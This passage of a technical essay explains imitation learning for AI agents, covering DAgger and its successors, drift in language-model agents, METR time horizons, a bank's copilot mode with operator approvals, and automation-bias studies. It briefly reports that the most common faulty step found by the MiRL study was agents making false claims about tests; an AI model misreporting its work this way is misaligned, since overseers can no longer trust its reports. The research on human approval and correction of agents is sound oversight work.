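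The proof considers two machines, each with its own expert. The learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which machine it will control. Both machines settle down if left alone, but each expert's way of steering would destabilise the other machine. Doing nothing would be safe but would imitate the experts poorly. Any smooth policy that imitates the demonstrations well destabilises one of the machines, and its small errors then grow with each step. As an illustration, an error of one millimetre that grows by 20% at each step exceeds nine metres after 50 steps.

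The result covers imitators that are smooth, choose actions from the current state alone and are either deterministic or add the same kind of noise everywhere. It also assumes that the learner does not know how the machine responds and cannot practise on it or consult the expert again. Simchowitz and colleagues found that relaxing some of these restrictions can help. In their simulation, a diffusion policy, which can produce several distinct actions in the same state, drifted less than ordinary behaviour cloning, and committing to four or eight actions at a time reduced the drift further. Sending the machine no commands eventually beat every learned policy, however. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states also help. But if the machine may be unstable, no method that learns only from demonstrations avoids exponential growth in error in the worst case.

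Tool calls differ from steering in a way that matters for the theorem, because a policy can learn to choose exactly the button the operator would. In those states it makes no error that could grow. A predicted steering angle, however, is almost never exactly right. The guarantees of Ross and Bagnell and of Foster and colleagues require a high probability of an exact match. Simchowitz and colleagues show that this is unattainable in general for continuous actions. With discrete actions, the damage grows at most quadratically with the length of the task.

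Most of T-Tech's commands are discrete in this sense, since each click names its target's `control_id`. Chat messages are harder to classify because they consist of discrete tokens but can be worded in so many ways that an agent will rarely reproduce the operator's wording. A slightly colder reply might lead a customer to write something different, and the conversation could drift from there. The theorem concerns smooth physical systems, so it doesn't establish how often that happens.

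### Drift in language-model agents

Lauffer and colleagues measured how far two student models moved away from their expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, over the course of a software repair. The students had 7 and 32 billion parameters and had learned from the expert by behaviour cloning. The team picked ten repair problems at random and generated 50 runs for each model. At every turn, an embedding model converted the full history into a list of 4,096 numbers, giving similar numbers to histories with similar content. The team then treated each list as a point and compared the students' cloud of points with the expert's, using a distance that reflects both the centre and the spread of each cloud.

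The distance between the students' runs and the expert's dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then climbed more slowly. Random subsets of the expert's runs stayed close to each other, so ordinary variation between runs does not explain the growth. The students ended up in different states from the expert, even though they were trained to imitate it.

The distance can increase without the work getting worse. Each history includes everything the agent wrote earlier, so a difference in the student's style carries into every later turn. A student may also fix the problem correctly in a different way. The measurement confirms covariate shift but does not show how many failures it caused.

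Sinha and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of mistakes. They gave models a dictionary that assigned whole numbers to five-letter words. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of those tested without written reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of getting through turn 15 without an error. Under $p^T$, that corresponds to about 95.5% accuracy per turn.

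However, accuracy fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues judged each turn by whether the model had correctly updated its own previous total, so an old mistake did not automatically make later turns wrong. To find out why accuracy still fell, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the largest models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, remained nearly perfect. The more errors the history contained, the worse they did, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Larger models coped better with long histories, but not with histories that contained errors.

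Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before each answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task rather than continue the existing pattern, or that removing earlier reasoning from the history may have made them treat each turn afresh. Asking models to check their own totals gave mixed results. Deleting older turns worked well, but only because the model needed nothing except the latest total.

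T-Tech's policy looks more like the vulnerable models, because operators' traces contain actions without reasons and the policy learns to produce actions directly. Deleting an incorrect message from the policy's state would not fix the error, since the customer has already read it. However, Sinha and colleagues warn that fine-tuning for a specific task could change the result, and adding numbers is very different from customer support.

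They also looked for the pattern in more realistic work, using annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They estimated that something like self-conditioning appeared in about 20% of failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). These figures come from reading descriptions of failed runs, so they exclude agents that made an early mistake and recovered. The figures are some evidence that the problem occurs outside the laboratory task, but not a reliable estimate of how often.

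### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

The best-known measurements of long tasks use human working time instead of the number of actions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tests agents on more than a hundred software tasks. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by an expert's working time, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is defined the same way for an 80% success rate. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes this measure of an agent's ability from the horizon of a task, which is the number of steps the task requires. Working time and step count don't always match, since reading a long contract may take a person an hour and an agent one action.

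Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. That gap is a rough test of the independent-error model. If an agent made fatal mistakes at a constant rate per minute of human work, the ratio of the two horizons would be

$$\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.8} \approx 3.1,$$

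whatever the rate. An agent with Opus 4.5's 50% horizon would then have an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. The measured ratio is nearly 11. Compared with the model's prediction, Opus 4.5 fails more often on short tasks and holds up better on long ones. The probable reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Some short tasks defeat the agent on almost every attempt, while it completes some long ones reliably.

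Newer models have longer 50% horizons, but the estimates are less certain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that its suite contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. When Claude Mythos later reached about 16 hours, Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that an even chance of success is a low bar. He noted that its performance at 80% was much lower and that there were no data at 95% or 99%. The 95% and 99% levels are more relevant for a bank.

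*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, attributes the horizon's growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, together with improved reasoning and tool use. An agent repairing software can run the tests, see that its change failed and try again. But Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that METR itself describes its tasks as "unpunishing". In support work, an agent may not be able to retry after a critical action, such as cancelling the wrong phone number and leaving a customer without service.

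Performance may also improve more slowly on real work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the length of tasks AI could handle at an 80% success rate inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. He attributes the difference to the messiness of real work, which mechanically scored benchmarks tend to leave out.

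### From 65% per action to a whole case

Under the independent-error model, T-Tech's policy, with 65% accuracy, would complete about one in a hundred ten-action cases ($0.65^{10} \approx 0.013$). The quadratic bound is uninformative here because, with $\varepsilon = 0.35$ and $T = 10$, it allows an extra cost of 35, more than the ten steps in the case.

The 1% figure is misleading largely because the 65% measures agreement with one recorded action, and other actions may have worked as well. If half of the disagreements were equally good choices, the real accuracy per action would be 82.5%, and the same formula would give a success rate of about 15%. If four in five were equally good, the formula would give 48%. Because the estimate depends so heavily on this unknown share, it is of little use for deciding what the agent may do alone.

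Assuming that every case is equally difficult also distorts the result. Suppose the policy has 95% accuracy per step on half of the cases, which are routine, and 35% on the rest. The average is still 65%, but the policy completes about 60% of the routine cases and almost none of the others, or 30% overall. The average describes neither group, which is a reason to automate one slice of traffic at a time.

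Where an action only moves the agent between screens, the agent can recover from a mistake, which raises the success rate further. The size of the increase depends on how accurate the agent is after a mistake. The 65% figure may overstate that accuracy because T-Tech's test cases came partly from copilot sessions, in which operators had replaced bad critical actions before they reached the customer. An agent working alone would have to continue from its own bad message. Handing doubtful actions to an operator reduces the number of steps the agent must complete in a row without help, but only if the agent recognises which actions are doubtful.

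## Correcting the agent in the states it reaches

Recordings of competent operators seldom show how to continue after an agent's own mistakes. DAgger collects those missing examples over repeated rounds of training.

### One round of DAgger

Ross and colleagues collect the data with a mixture of the two policies. In round $i$,

$$\pi_i = \beta_i\,\pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\,\hat\pi_i,$$

which means that at each step the expert $\pi^*$ acts with probability $\beta_i$, and otherwise the learner $\hat\pi_i$ acts. A round goes as follows:

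1. Run the mixture on a batch of tasks.
2. Record the expert's action in every state the run visits, including those where the learner acted.
3. Add the new pairs of state and action to those from all earlier rounds.
4. Train the next learner on the whole collection, as in behaviour cloning.
5. Lower β and start the next round.

β usually starts at 1, so the first round is plain behaviour cloning. After the last round, engineers keep the learner that did best in validation.

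A shortened version of the eSIM case has three actions: asking which kind of SIM the customer wants, clicking "Replace number" and confirming the change. The customer is simulated because the learner's mistakes have to be carried out. In the second round β is 0.5, and random draws in one run pick the learner, then the expert, then the learner again.

| State | Learner's choice | Expert's action (recorded) | Who acts |
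|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The customer asks for her old number | Ask where to deliver the new SIM card | Ask: eSIM or separate SIM? | Learner |
| 2. She writes "What delivery?" | Ask for her address | Apologise and ask: eSIM or separate SIM? | Expert |
| 3. She answers "eSIM" | Offer to order a SIM card | Click "Replace number" | Learner |

The run fails, but it still yields three correct examples. The second shows how to answer a customer puzzled by a delivery she never asked for. The third shows that the normal procedure applies again once somebody has cleared up the mistake, even if the mistaken message is still in the chat.

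If the first round produced 1,000 three-step traces and the second adds 200, the next learner trains on 3,600 pairs. β then drops to 0.25, which raises the chance that the learner takes all three steps itself from 12.5% to 42%. Longer tasks need a much smaller β, because even at β = 0.02 the learner takes every step of a 50-step task itself only 36% of the time.

Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on two video games. In one, a racing game, a person steered and a simple linear controller learned from the recordings. With behaviour cloning, extra laps brought no improvement because the laps were nearly identical and contained almost no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of about one lap each.

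In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that jumped well before each obstacle, so it never got stuck against one. The cloned learner often did. DAgger's learners encountered this during training and learned to get free. Halving β each round worked slightly better than setting it to zero after the first, probably because the expert occasionally freed a stuck Mario, which let the run reach new places. Lowering β by only a tenth each round slowed learning considerably.

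### What one mistake costs

For behaviour cloning, the extra cost can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross and colleagues prove that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of DAgger's learners satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1),$$

where $J$ is total cost and the last term does not grow with $T$. The error rate $\varepsilon_N$ belongs to the best single policy that training could have found in hindsight, and it covers the states visited in all $N$ rounds rather than the expert's states alone.

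The new quantity is $u$, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Formally, let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and leaving the rest of the task to the expert. Then

$$Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,\pi^*(s)) \;\le\; u$$

for every action and every state the learner reaches.

The bound $uT\varepsilon$ comes from comparing a series of runs. The expert takes every step in the first run. In the next, the learner takes the first step and the expert the rest, and so on until the learner takes them all. Two neighbouring runs differ only in who takes one particular step. The learner chooses differently from the expert at that step with probability $\varepsilon_t$, and since the expert finishes the task, a different choice adds at most $u$ to the total loss. Summing over the $T$ steps gives $u\sum_t \varepsilon_t = uT\varepsilon$.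 The argument depends on the learner's error rate in states that the learner itself reached, which are the states DAgger trains on.

Suppose a task has 50 steps and the learner errs on 1% of them. If an operator can undo every mistake in two clicks, as when the learner opens the wrong procedure, $u$ is 2 and the extra cost is at most about 1 step. If a mistake can ruin everything that follows, $u$ is 50 and the bound is 25, the same as for behaviour cloning. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that their method improves the guarantee only where the expert can recover.

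A single irreversible action makes $u$ large, so the bound is pessimistic for office work, where most clicks do no lasting harm. But the proof adds up the steps one at a time, so each step can have its own $u$. If 48 of the 50 steps have a $u$ of 2 and two have a $u$ of 50, the bound is $0.01 \times (48 \times 2 + 2 \times 50) = 1.96$. The two irreversible steps account for about half of this, which is a good reason to keep a human on those steps longest.

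The theorem does not fully carry over to language models because it assumes a strongly convex loss, which roughly means that training has one clear best answer. Neural networks do not guarantee this. DAgger also cannot supply information missing from the state, so if operators act on such information, $\varepsilon_N$ stays high no matter how many rounds engineers run.

### Who decides when the expert steps in

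DAgger requires the expert's answer in every state, even where the learner is in control. A stronger language model can supply those answers more easily than a person can. Wu, Shentu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RoboCopilot* that a person can use a steering wheel to relabel a recorded drive, but has no obvious way to relabel a robot arm's recorded movements. Later methods require less from the expert and differ mainly in who decides when the expert takes over.

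| Method | Who or what decides | States that get the expert's action |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger | A random draw at each step | All visited states |
| AggreVaTe | A switch point set for each run | States from the switch onwards |
| Human-gated DAgger | The person watching | States in which the person is in control |
| SafeDAgger | A model that predicts disagreement with the expert | States that the model flags |
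| LazyDAgger | The same kind of model, with a stricter test for handing back | States in which the expert is in control |

Ross and Bagnell introduced AggreVaTe in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014). In its sampling scheme, as Li and colleagues summarise it, the learner begins the task and the expert completes it from a chosen point. Because the expert finishes the task, the whole run can be judged by its outcome, which later became important for language-model agents.

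In human-gated DAgger, a person watches the learner, takes control when something goes wrong and gives it back afterward. Wu and colleagues built a two-armed mobile robot for this, with controls that move along with its arms so a person can take over at any moment. On an industrial picking task, a policy trained on 36 ordinary demonstrations succeeded 66.7% of the time, while one trained on 12 demonstrations and 24 runs with human corrections succeeded 77.7% of the time. On a part-transport task, with 20 runs in total, corrections raised the success rate from 58.3% to 91.7%. These percentages are consistent with as few as 18 trials on the first task and 12 on the second, so the differences may be only two and four successes. The corrected runs also took less human work, since people controlled the robot for only part of each one.

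Wu and colleagues also ran simulations in which a trained policy replaced the person. Because that policy could not judge when to intervene, it stepped in whenever its action differed from the learner's by more than a set amount. With 40 runs, corrections and demonstrations from the same expert policy worked equally well for picking up a can (93% success each), but corrections worked better for passing an object between two arms (93% against 83%).

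A person watching for mistakes has to watch constantly, and any mistake they miss goes uncorrected. SafeDAgger replaces the watcher with a second model trained to predict when the learner would depart too far from the expert. LazyDAgger keeps the expert in control until the learner's choices are close to the expert's again, so control switches between them less often. In both methods, the second model may be unreliable in unfamiliar states, where the learner most needs help.

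### Two tests on agents that repair software

Li and colleagues applied DAgger to language-model agents with few changes. The learners were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the expert was a Qwen3 coding model with 30 billion. At each turn of a software repair, a random draw decided whether the learner or the expert acted, and the expert's probability of acting fell during training. The expert supplied an action at every turn, even when the learner acted. The team took 2,338 training tasks and 100 evaluation tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of real software problems with tests. They also evaluated the learners on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 bug reports from real projects, leaving out 34 because the software would not build.

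They compared the method with behaviour cloning on successful expert runs and with **on-policy distillation**, a more recent way to train on the learner's own states. In on-policy distillation, the learner completes the whole run, and the expert then gives a probability for each token the learner wrote. Training reduces the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*) = \sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid s)}{\pi^*(v\mid s)},$$

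where $v$ runs over the possible next tokens. The divergence is zero when learner and expert agree, and large when the learner favours tokens that the expert considers unlikely.

In the eSIM example, DAgger would train the learner on the expert's reply to "What delivery?" On-policy distillation would make the learner less likely to ask for the address, but it would directly reinforce the better reply only if the learner happened to write it. On-policy distillation also requires the expert's token probabilities, which providers of closed models often withhold and human operators can't give.

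The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model solved.

| Training | 4B, SWE-Gym | 4B, Verified | 8B, SWE-Gym | 8B, Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 7.7 |
| Behaviour cloning | 15.0 | 22.9 | 12.0 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 16.0 | 23.4 | 16.0 | 26.2 |
| Learner starts, expert finishes | 16.0 | 24.5 | 17.0 | 27.3 |
| DAgger-style mixing | 17.0 | 27.3 | 19.0 | 29.8 |

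DAgger-style mixing comes first in every column, but some of its leads are tiny. With the 4B model, it beat on-policy distillation by one task on the 100 SWE-Gym tasks and by about 18 tasks out of 466 on SWE-bench Verified. If the two SWE-bench Verified scores were independent samples, a 95% interval for the difference would run from roughly −2 to 10 points, though a task-by-task comparison could narrow it. The 8B model's 6.4-point lead over behaviour cloning is more certain, with an interval of about 1 to 12 points.

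Li and colleagues also checked whether the method reduced covariate shift. They had the 4B learners attempt 100 tasks and measured the KL divergence from the expert in the states the learners reached. Under behaviour cloning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger-style mixing, it stayed near 0.10. The rise suggests that further training on expert traces made the learner imitate the expert less well in its own states, as the theory would predict. After about 3,000 training samples, the divergence was still near 0.126 with on-policy distillation but had already reached 0.10 with DAgger-style mixing. Early in training, a weak learner's mistakes soon lead it into states where the expert's guidance teaches it little. With mixing, the expert takes some of the turns, which keeps early runs in states that are more useful for learning.

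The team had Claude Opus 4.7 read each unsuccessful run and name one main cause. The 4B model submitted a repair for 97.6% of tasks after cloning and 97.9% after DAgger-style mixing, up from 52.1% before training. Syntax or runtime errors were the main cause of 20.3% of the failed repairs after cloning and 15.9% after mixing. Li and colleagues conclude that the main remaining bottleneck is the amount of text the model can handle, because 57.5% of the runs without a repair exceeded that limit. But only about ten runs ended without a repair, while some 330 ended with a wrong one.

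Lauffer and colleagues let the learner start each repair and switched to the expert at a random turn within the first 30. The expert received the history in its own format, with no hint that another model had written it. In one run, the learner searched for the bug for 29 turns without success, and the expert then found and fixed it. The team kept only runs that passed the project's tests and trained the learner only on the expert's part.

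They report relative gains over behaviour cloning of 14% for a 7-billion-parameter learner and 13% for a 32-billion-parameter one. The larger model solved 23 more SWE-bench Verified tasks when trained on 961 corrected runs plus 961 expert traces than when trained on 2,000 expert traces, a gain of 4.6 percentage points. It is less clear which benchmark the 14% comes from, because the abstract names SWE-bench Verified but a table of results for the same learner uses SWE-bench Lite, a different set of tasks.

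The best 32B model solved 40.0%, about the same as the 40.2% published for SWE-smith-LM-32B, which was trained by cloning alone. SWE-smith-LM-32B scored 36.4% when Lauffer and colleagues ran it themselves, and this score is the fairer comparison because it comes from the same set-up. However, the new method's 3.6-point gain over that score is slightly smaller than the 3.8-point difference between the two scores for SWE-smith-LM-32B.

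SWE-bench Verified has known faults as well. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that many of the tasks it had audited have tests that reject correct fixes, and that models had seen some of the problems in training. Competing training methods face the same faulty tests, so the faults probably distort the methods' scores more than the differences between those scores. Together the two studies make a reasonable case that correcting an agent in the states it reaches helps, but the size of the benefit remains uncertain. Both studies also used language models as the experts, and these can answer at every turn of thousands of runs.

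### Mistakes that show only later

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* that DAgger does not suit such agents. DAgger's expert has to name the right action at every step, but many actions prove right or wrong only later, when a tool returns its result or the task fails. DAgger also trains on the expert's answers even when they are wrong.

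An alternative, SCoRe, lets the learner finish its run before the expert intervenes. The expert then reads the whole run, finds the earliest error and replaces that one step. The learner continues from there, and if it fails again, the expert corrects the next error, up to five times. A corrected run enters the training data only if it ends in the right answer, which filters out many of the expert's bad corrections. Reinforcement learning follows, with new attempts starting just before the original error.

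Lyu and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter learner on eight sets of mathematics and multi-step factual questions, using a 72-billion-parameter model as the expert. With the same number of tasks, the learner averaged 43.0 points after behaviour cloning and 46.1 after training on corrected runs. Reinforcement learning then raised the average to 52.3, slightly above the expert's 51.1. Two-thirds of the improvement over cloning therefore came after the imitation stage.

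The paper also claims that the extra cost under SCoRe is at most $T\varepsilon$, without the factor $u$. The proof assumes that whenever the learner and expert agree on an action, the learner's cost is no higher than the expert's would have been. This assumption fails when an earlier mistake has done lasting damage. For example, a learner that has cancelled the wrong phone number may choose every later action correctly and still leave the customer without service. Neither SCoRe nor DAgger removes the cost of irreversible mistakes.

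The objection about late evidence holds for single-step labels, but not for every descendant of DAgger. Lauffer and colleagues have the expert finish the task so that the result can be tested, and they keep bad corrections that lead to a failed repair out of the training data. Li and colleagues don't check each label this way, yet their DAgger-style learner beat the version in which the expert finishes the task. The expert's errors evidently did not cancel the benefit, at least in software repair. Nobody has yet compared SCoRe with either method on the same tasks.

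A run can pass a check of the whole run despite containing bad steps. Some of Lauffer and colleagues' successful runs contained long loops, such as reading files 20 times in a row. Such runs made up only 3.6% of the data for the 32B model, but including them lowered its score from 40.0% to 36.4%. Training on the learner's part of each run as well as the expert's lowered the score to 31.8%, barely above the model's starting score of 31.2%.

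More recent work supports the worry that an expert can give poor guidance in states the learner reaches. In *Branching On-Policy Distillation*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe that when a learner has begun to repeat itself, the expert may assign high probability to further repetition and so encourage it. They added a rule-based penalty for repetition and misplaced formatting, which alone raised the mathematics score of ordinary on-policy distillation from 25.8% to 38.9%. Their main proposal, which samples several continuations from points where the learner is uncertain or disagrees with the expert, brought the score to 44.4%, so most of the total gain came from correcting a fault in the supervision.

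*MiRL* (Tian, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses corrections mainly to find out what to train on. As a command-line agent works, a model flags steps likely to lead to failure, and an expert replaces them so that the run can continue and expose later errors. This process found 12,746 faulty steps across 2,017 practice environments. Eight types of error accounted for 52.1% of them, and the most common was false claims about tests. The agent being trained then practises from the points where those errors occurred, and it earns a reward only if it passes the tests and avoids the error.

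The trained agent made these errors 43% to 57% less often in situations it had not practised. It scored 51.8% on the benchmark Terminal-Bench Lite, against 47.4% for a model trained on far more environments. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the scores were 21.3% and 20.6%. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 comparison is fairer, because Tian and colleagues had used Terminal-Bench Lite to choose which version of their model to report.

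Starting from an error requires recreating the state in which it occurred. Tian and colleagues reran the recorded commands in fresh copies of each environment and kept a starting point only if every output matched. Only 219 of 640 passed, because many outputs depended on the time, the network or chance. Nobody can rerun a live support chat, so a correction has to arrive before the message goes out.

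## Copilot mode as a source of corrections

In copilot mode, T-Tech's agent runs ordinary actions by itself but waits for an operator's approval before each critical one, so the operator can correct it in time. An operator who rejects a proposed action takes over from the same state and works until the next critical action, after which the agent continues.

An override can contain several steps. Suppose the agent proposes closing a chat, but the operator opens the customer's list of products and then writes to her about a second number. The log records both the rejected proposal and the steps the operator took instead. Operators create these records during their ordinary work, so T-Tech needs no separate labelling sessions.

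However, Borovkov and colleagues get accept-or-reject feedback only for critical actions. If the agent opens the wrong procedure and proposes a message based on it, the operator rejects the message. The log attaches the rejection to the message, although the mistake was opening the wrong procedure.

### Which suggestions operators accept

Over one week in production, operators accepted 91.7% of the transfers the agent proposed, 86.73% of the clicks and 84.81% of the closings. They accepted only 50.81% of the chat messages, a lower rate that Borovkov and colleagues attribute to tone, wording and the bank's rules on what staff may write.

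Unlike the offline test, these rates credit the agent for valid alternatives, because an operator can approve an action he would not have chosen.

Few cases would be completed without an override, though. The eSIM case has two messages, one critical click and one closing. If operators decided on each independently at the average acceptance rates, they would accept all four about 19% of the time ($0.5081^2 \times 0.8673 \times 0.8481$), so roughly four such cases in five would yield at least one correction.

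### Why operators reject suggestions

T-Tech collected 9,370 rejections over four days and sorted them into seven groups by what the agent had proposed and what the operator did instead. Annotators then read 100 random examples from each group, with the full context, and noted why the operator had rejected the proposal. The team extrapolated the results to all the rejections.

| Cause | Estimated share | Typical cases |
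|---|---|---|
| Model error | 43.2% | Opening the wrong screen, closing too early, answering one question out of two |
| Acceptable but rejected | 37.2% | Operator softens the wording, makes an optional check or takes another permitted route |
| Environment limits | 6.9% | Customer sends a photograph, or the case needs a phone call |
| Other | 12.7% | Rare cases with no stable pattern |

With 100 examples per group, sampling error on each share is at most about four percentage points. But the annotators used their own judgement to distinguish errors from preferences, and Borovkov and colleagues don't report how often two annotators agreed.

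So more than a third of the rejected suggestions were usable. If that share also holds for chat messages alone, about 69% of the proposed messages were usable, while operators accepted 51%.

The team suspects that its software caused up to 26% of all rejections, or as much as three-fifths of the model errors, by leaving out or cutting off part of the context, such as an important message or the record of earlier actions. Further training cannot fix these cases and may teach the policy to guess.

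### What the corrections add to training

T-Tech collected a week of corrections and mixed them with ordinary logged actions in different amounts to find out whether corrections improve the policy. The engineers tested each resulting policy on logged cases and on 2,500 cases in which an operator had rejected a suggestion. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Logged examples | Corrections | Logged cases | Rejected cases |
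|---|---|---|---|
| 170,000 | 0 | 71.25 | 14.88 |
| 170,000 | 40,000 | 71.07 | 25.72 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 59.10 | 17.60 |
| 100,000 | 20,000 | 69.77 | 21.76 |
| 100,000 | 40,000 | 69.52 | 25.74 |
| 50,000 | 20,000 | 67.25 | 22.92 |
| 40,000 | 40,000 | 59.11 | 19.96 |

Adding 40,000 corrections to the largest set of logs raised accuracy on rejected cases by almost 11 points and left ordinary accuracy nearly unchanged. With 100,000 logged examples, each doubling of the corrections added about four points, with no sign yet of levelling off. With 40,000 corrections, increasing the logged examples from 100,000 to 170,000 did not improve accuracy on rejected cases. The supply of corrections, rather than logs, evidently limits accuracy on these cases, which fits the flattening T-Tech saw when it added more recordings of ordinary work.

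Borovkov and colleagues don't explain why the policy trained on 100,000 logged examples and 10,000 corrections scored ten points lower on logged cases than the one with 20,000 corrections. They report only one score for each mixture, so small differences between rows mean little.

The 11-point gain also probably overstates the new policy's improvement. The second test includes only cases where an operator rejected a deployed policy's suggestion. A model that differs from that policy for any reason has a better chance of scoring well than one that resembles it, which tends to repeat the rejected suggestion. The 25.72% score is also misleadingly low, because the test counts all rejected suggestions as wrong even though many were acceptable.

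An override also contains a comparison, because it shows which of two actions the operator preferred in the same state. **Direct Preference Optimisation** (DPO) trains a model on such pairs. If $a^+$ is the operator's action, $a^-$ the rejected proposal and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the policy before this training, DPO minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\lambda\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^-\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-\mid s)}\right]\right),$$

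where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the pairs count. The penalty falls as the model shifts probability from the rejected action towards the operator's. Anchored Preference Optimisation (APO) is a variant that also controls whether each action's own probability rises or falls.

Both methods made T-Tech's policy worse. On ordinary production cases, action accuracy fell from 76.03% to 69.97% with DPO and to 68.73% with APO. Borovkov and colleagues suggest three reasons:

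- The pairs come only from cases in which operators intervened, so training gives too much weight to difficult states.
- Many pairs express an operator's taste or caution, since the rejected action was acceptable.
- The same few contrasts recur. A model can lower its penalty by clicking more and writing less everywhere, without learning when a click is right.

The rejection counts support the last of these. In 42% of rejections, the agent proposed a message and the operator did something other than write. In another 3.9%, the agent proposed a click and the operator wrote to the customer instead.

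The two experiments differ in both data and training method, and either difference could explain the drop. In the successful experiment, engineers mixed corrections with a much larger number of ordinary examples, while in the other, the preference pairs came only from rejections. The result therefore does not show that preference training is unsuited to such feedback.

### Where copilot mode departs from DAgger

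Copilot mode records the operator's own choice mainly after a rejection, whereas DAgger records the expert's choice in every state. An acceptance shows only that the operator found the proposal good enough, and ordinary actions get no label.

Judging one step at a time is also hard. Borovkov and colleagues note that whether a step is acceptable may depend on what the agent does next, which the operator cannot know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) similarly argues that, for LLM agent approvals in general, the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself.

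Copilot mode differs more from DAgger in how it handles the agent's own mistakes. When the operator rejects the message about delivering a SIM card, the customer never receives it and never writes "What delivery?", so the log contains no example of recovering from that message. Copilot mode teaches the agent to avoid critical mistakes, but it teaches recovery only from ordinary ones, such as opening the wrong procedure, and from critical ones that an operator approved by accident. Human-gated DAgger interferes less, because the person watching can let a mistake happen before taking over.

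The missing continuation also limits how engineers can use the data. T-Tech would like to train on operators' judgements of whole sequences, which should be less noisy than judgements of single steps. That would require a copy of the BPM platform where the agent could finish cases without real customers, and the team has left this for future work.

Unlike the single expert in DAgger, operators also disagree with each other. One may reject a message that another would send unchanged, so some errors will remain no matter how many corrections engineers collect.

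Finally, unlike DAgger's expert, who answers independently of the learner's chosen action, a copilot's operator reads the proposal first, which can change his answer.

### How a suggestion changes the answer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount evidence against it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how far this bias can shift people's labels. Crowdworkers read 200 quotations, mostly about decisions to get vaccinated against COVID-19, and tagged them with themes from a list of 20. Five people tagged each quotation, and a tag counted if at least three chose it.

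Majorities of workers who tagged without help agreed with 40% of the tags that GPT-4 had assigned. When other workers saw GPT-4's tags first, their majorities agreed with 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the screen displayed the suggestions. GPT-4's F1 score, which balances missed tags against wrong ones, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 even though its tags had not changed. The number of quotations under one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19.

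An acceptance rate has the same weakness as the second score, because people see the model's answer before deciding whether it is right. The effect is probably largest for chat messages, where several wordings can be acceptable, just as several tags could fit a quotation. The decision to click "Replace number" leaves less room for interpretation.

Rejecting a suggestion can also take more work than accepting it. In T-Tech's copilot, an operator who rejects a suggestion must do the step by hand. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of imbalance on 2,784 people who checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves. Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong, and the other half only had to mark it.

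People who had to enter a value marked fewer figures as wrong and let more errors through. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the experiment as an example of automation bias. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no lower, at 68% against 66%. Requiring a copilot's users to enter a value might reduce needless rejections but leave some real errors unmarked.

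The kind of error mattered far more in this experiment than the effort. Participants caught 82% of slips such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors they could catch only by understanding the rules for valid figures. Similarly, a bank's operators will probably spot a mistyped phone number more easily than a plausible message that follows the wrong procedure.

People might learn to distrust a bad assistant, but apparently only if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five reasoning questions with an LLM that argued for an assigned answer. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they came to trust a consistently correct assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the wrong assistant persuaded them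 48% of the time and the correct one 38%.

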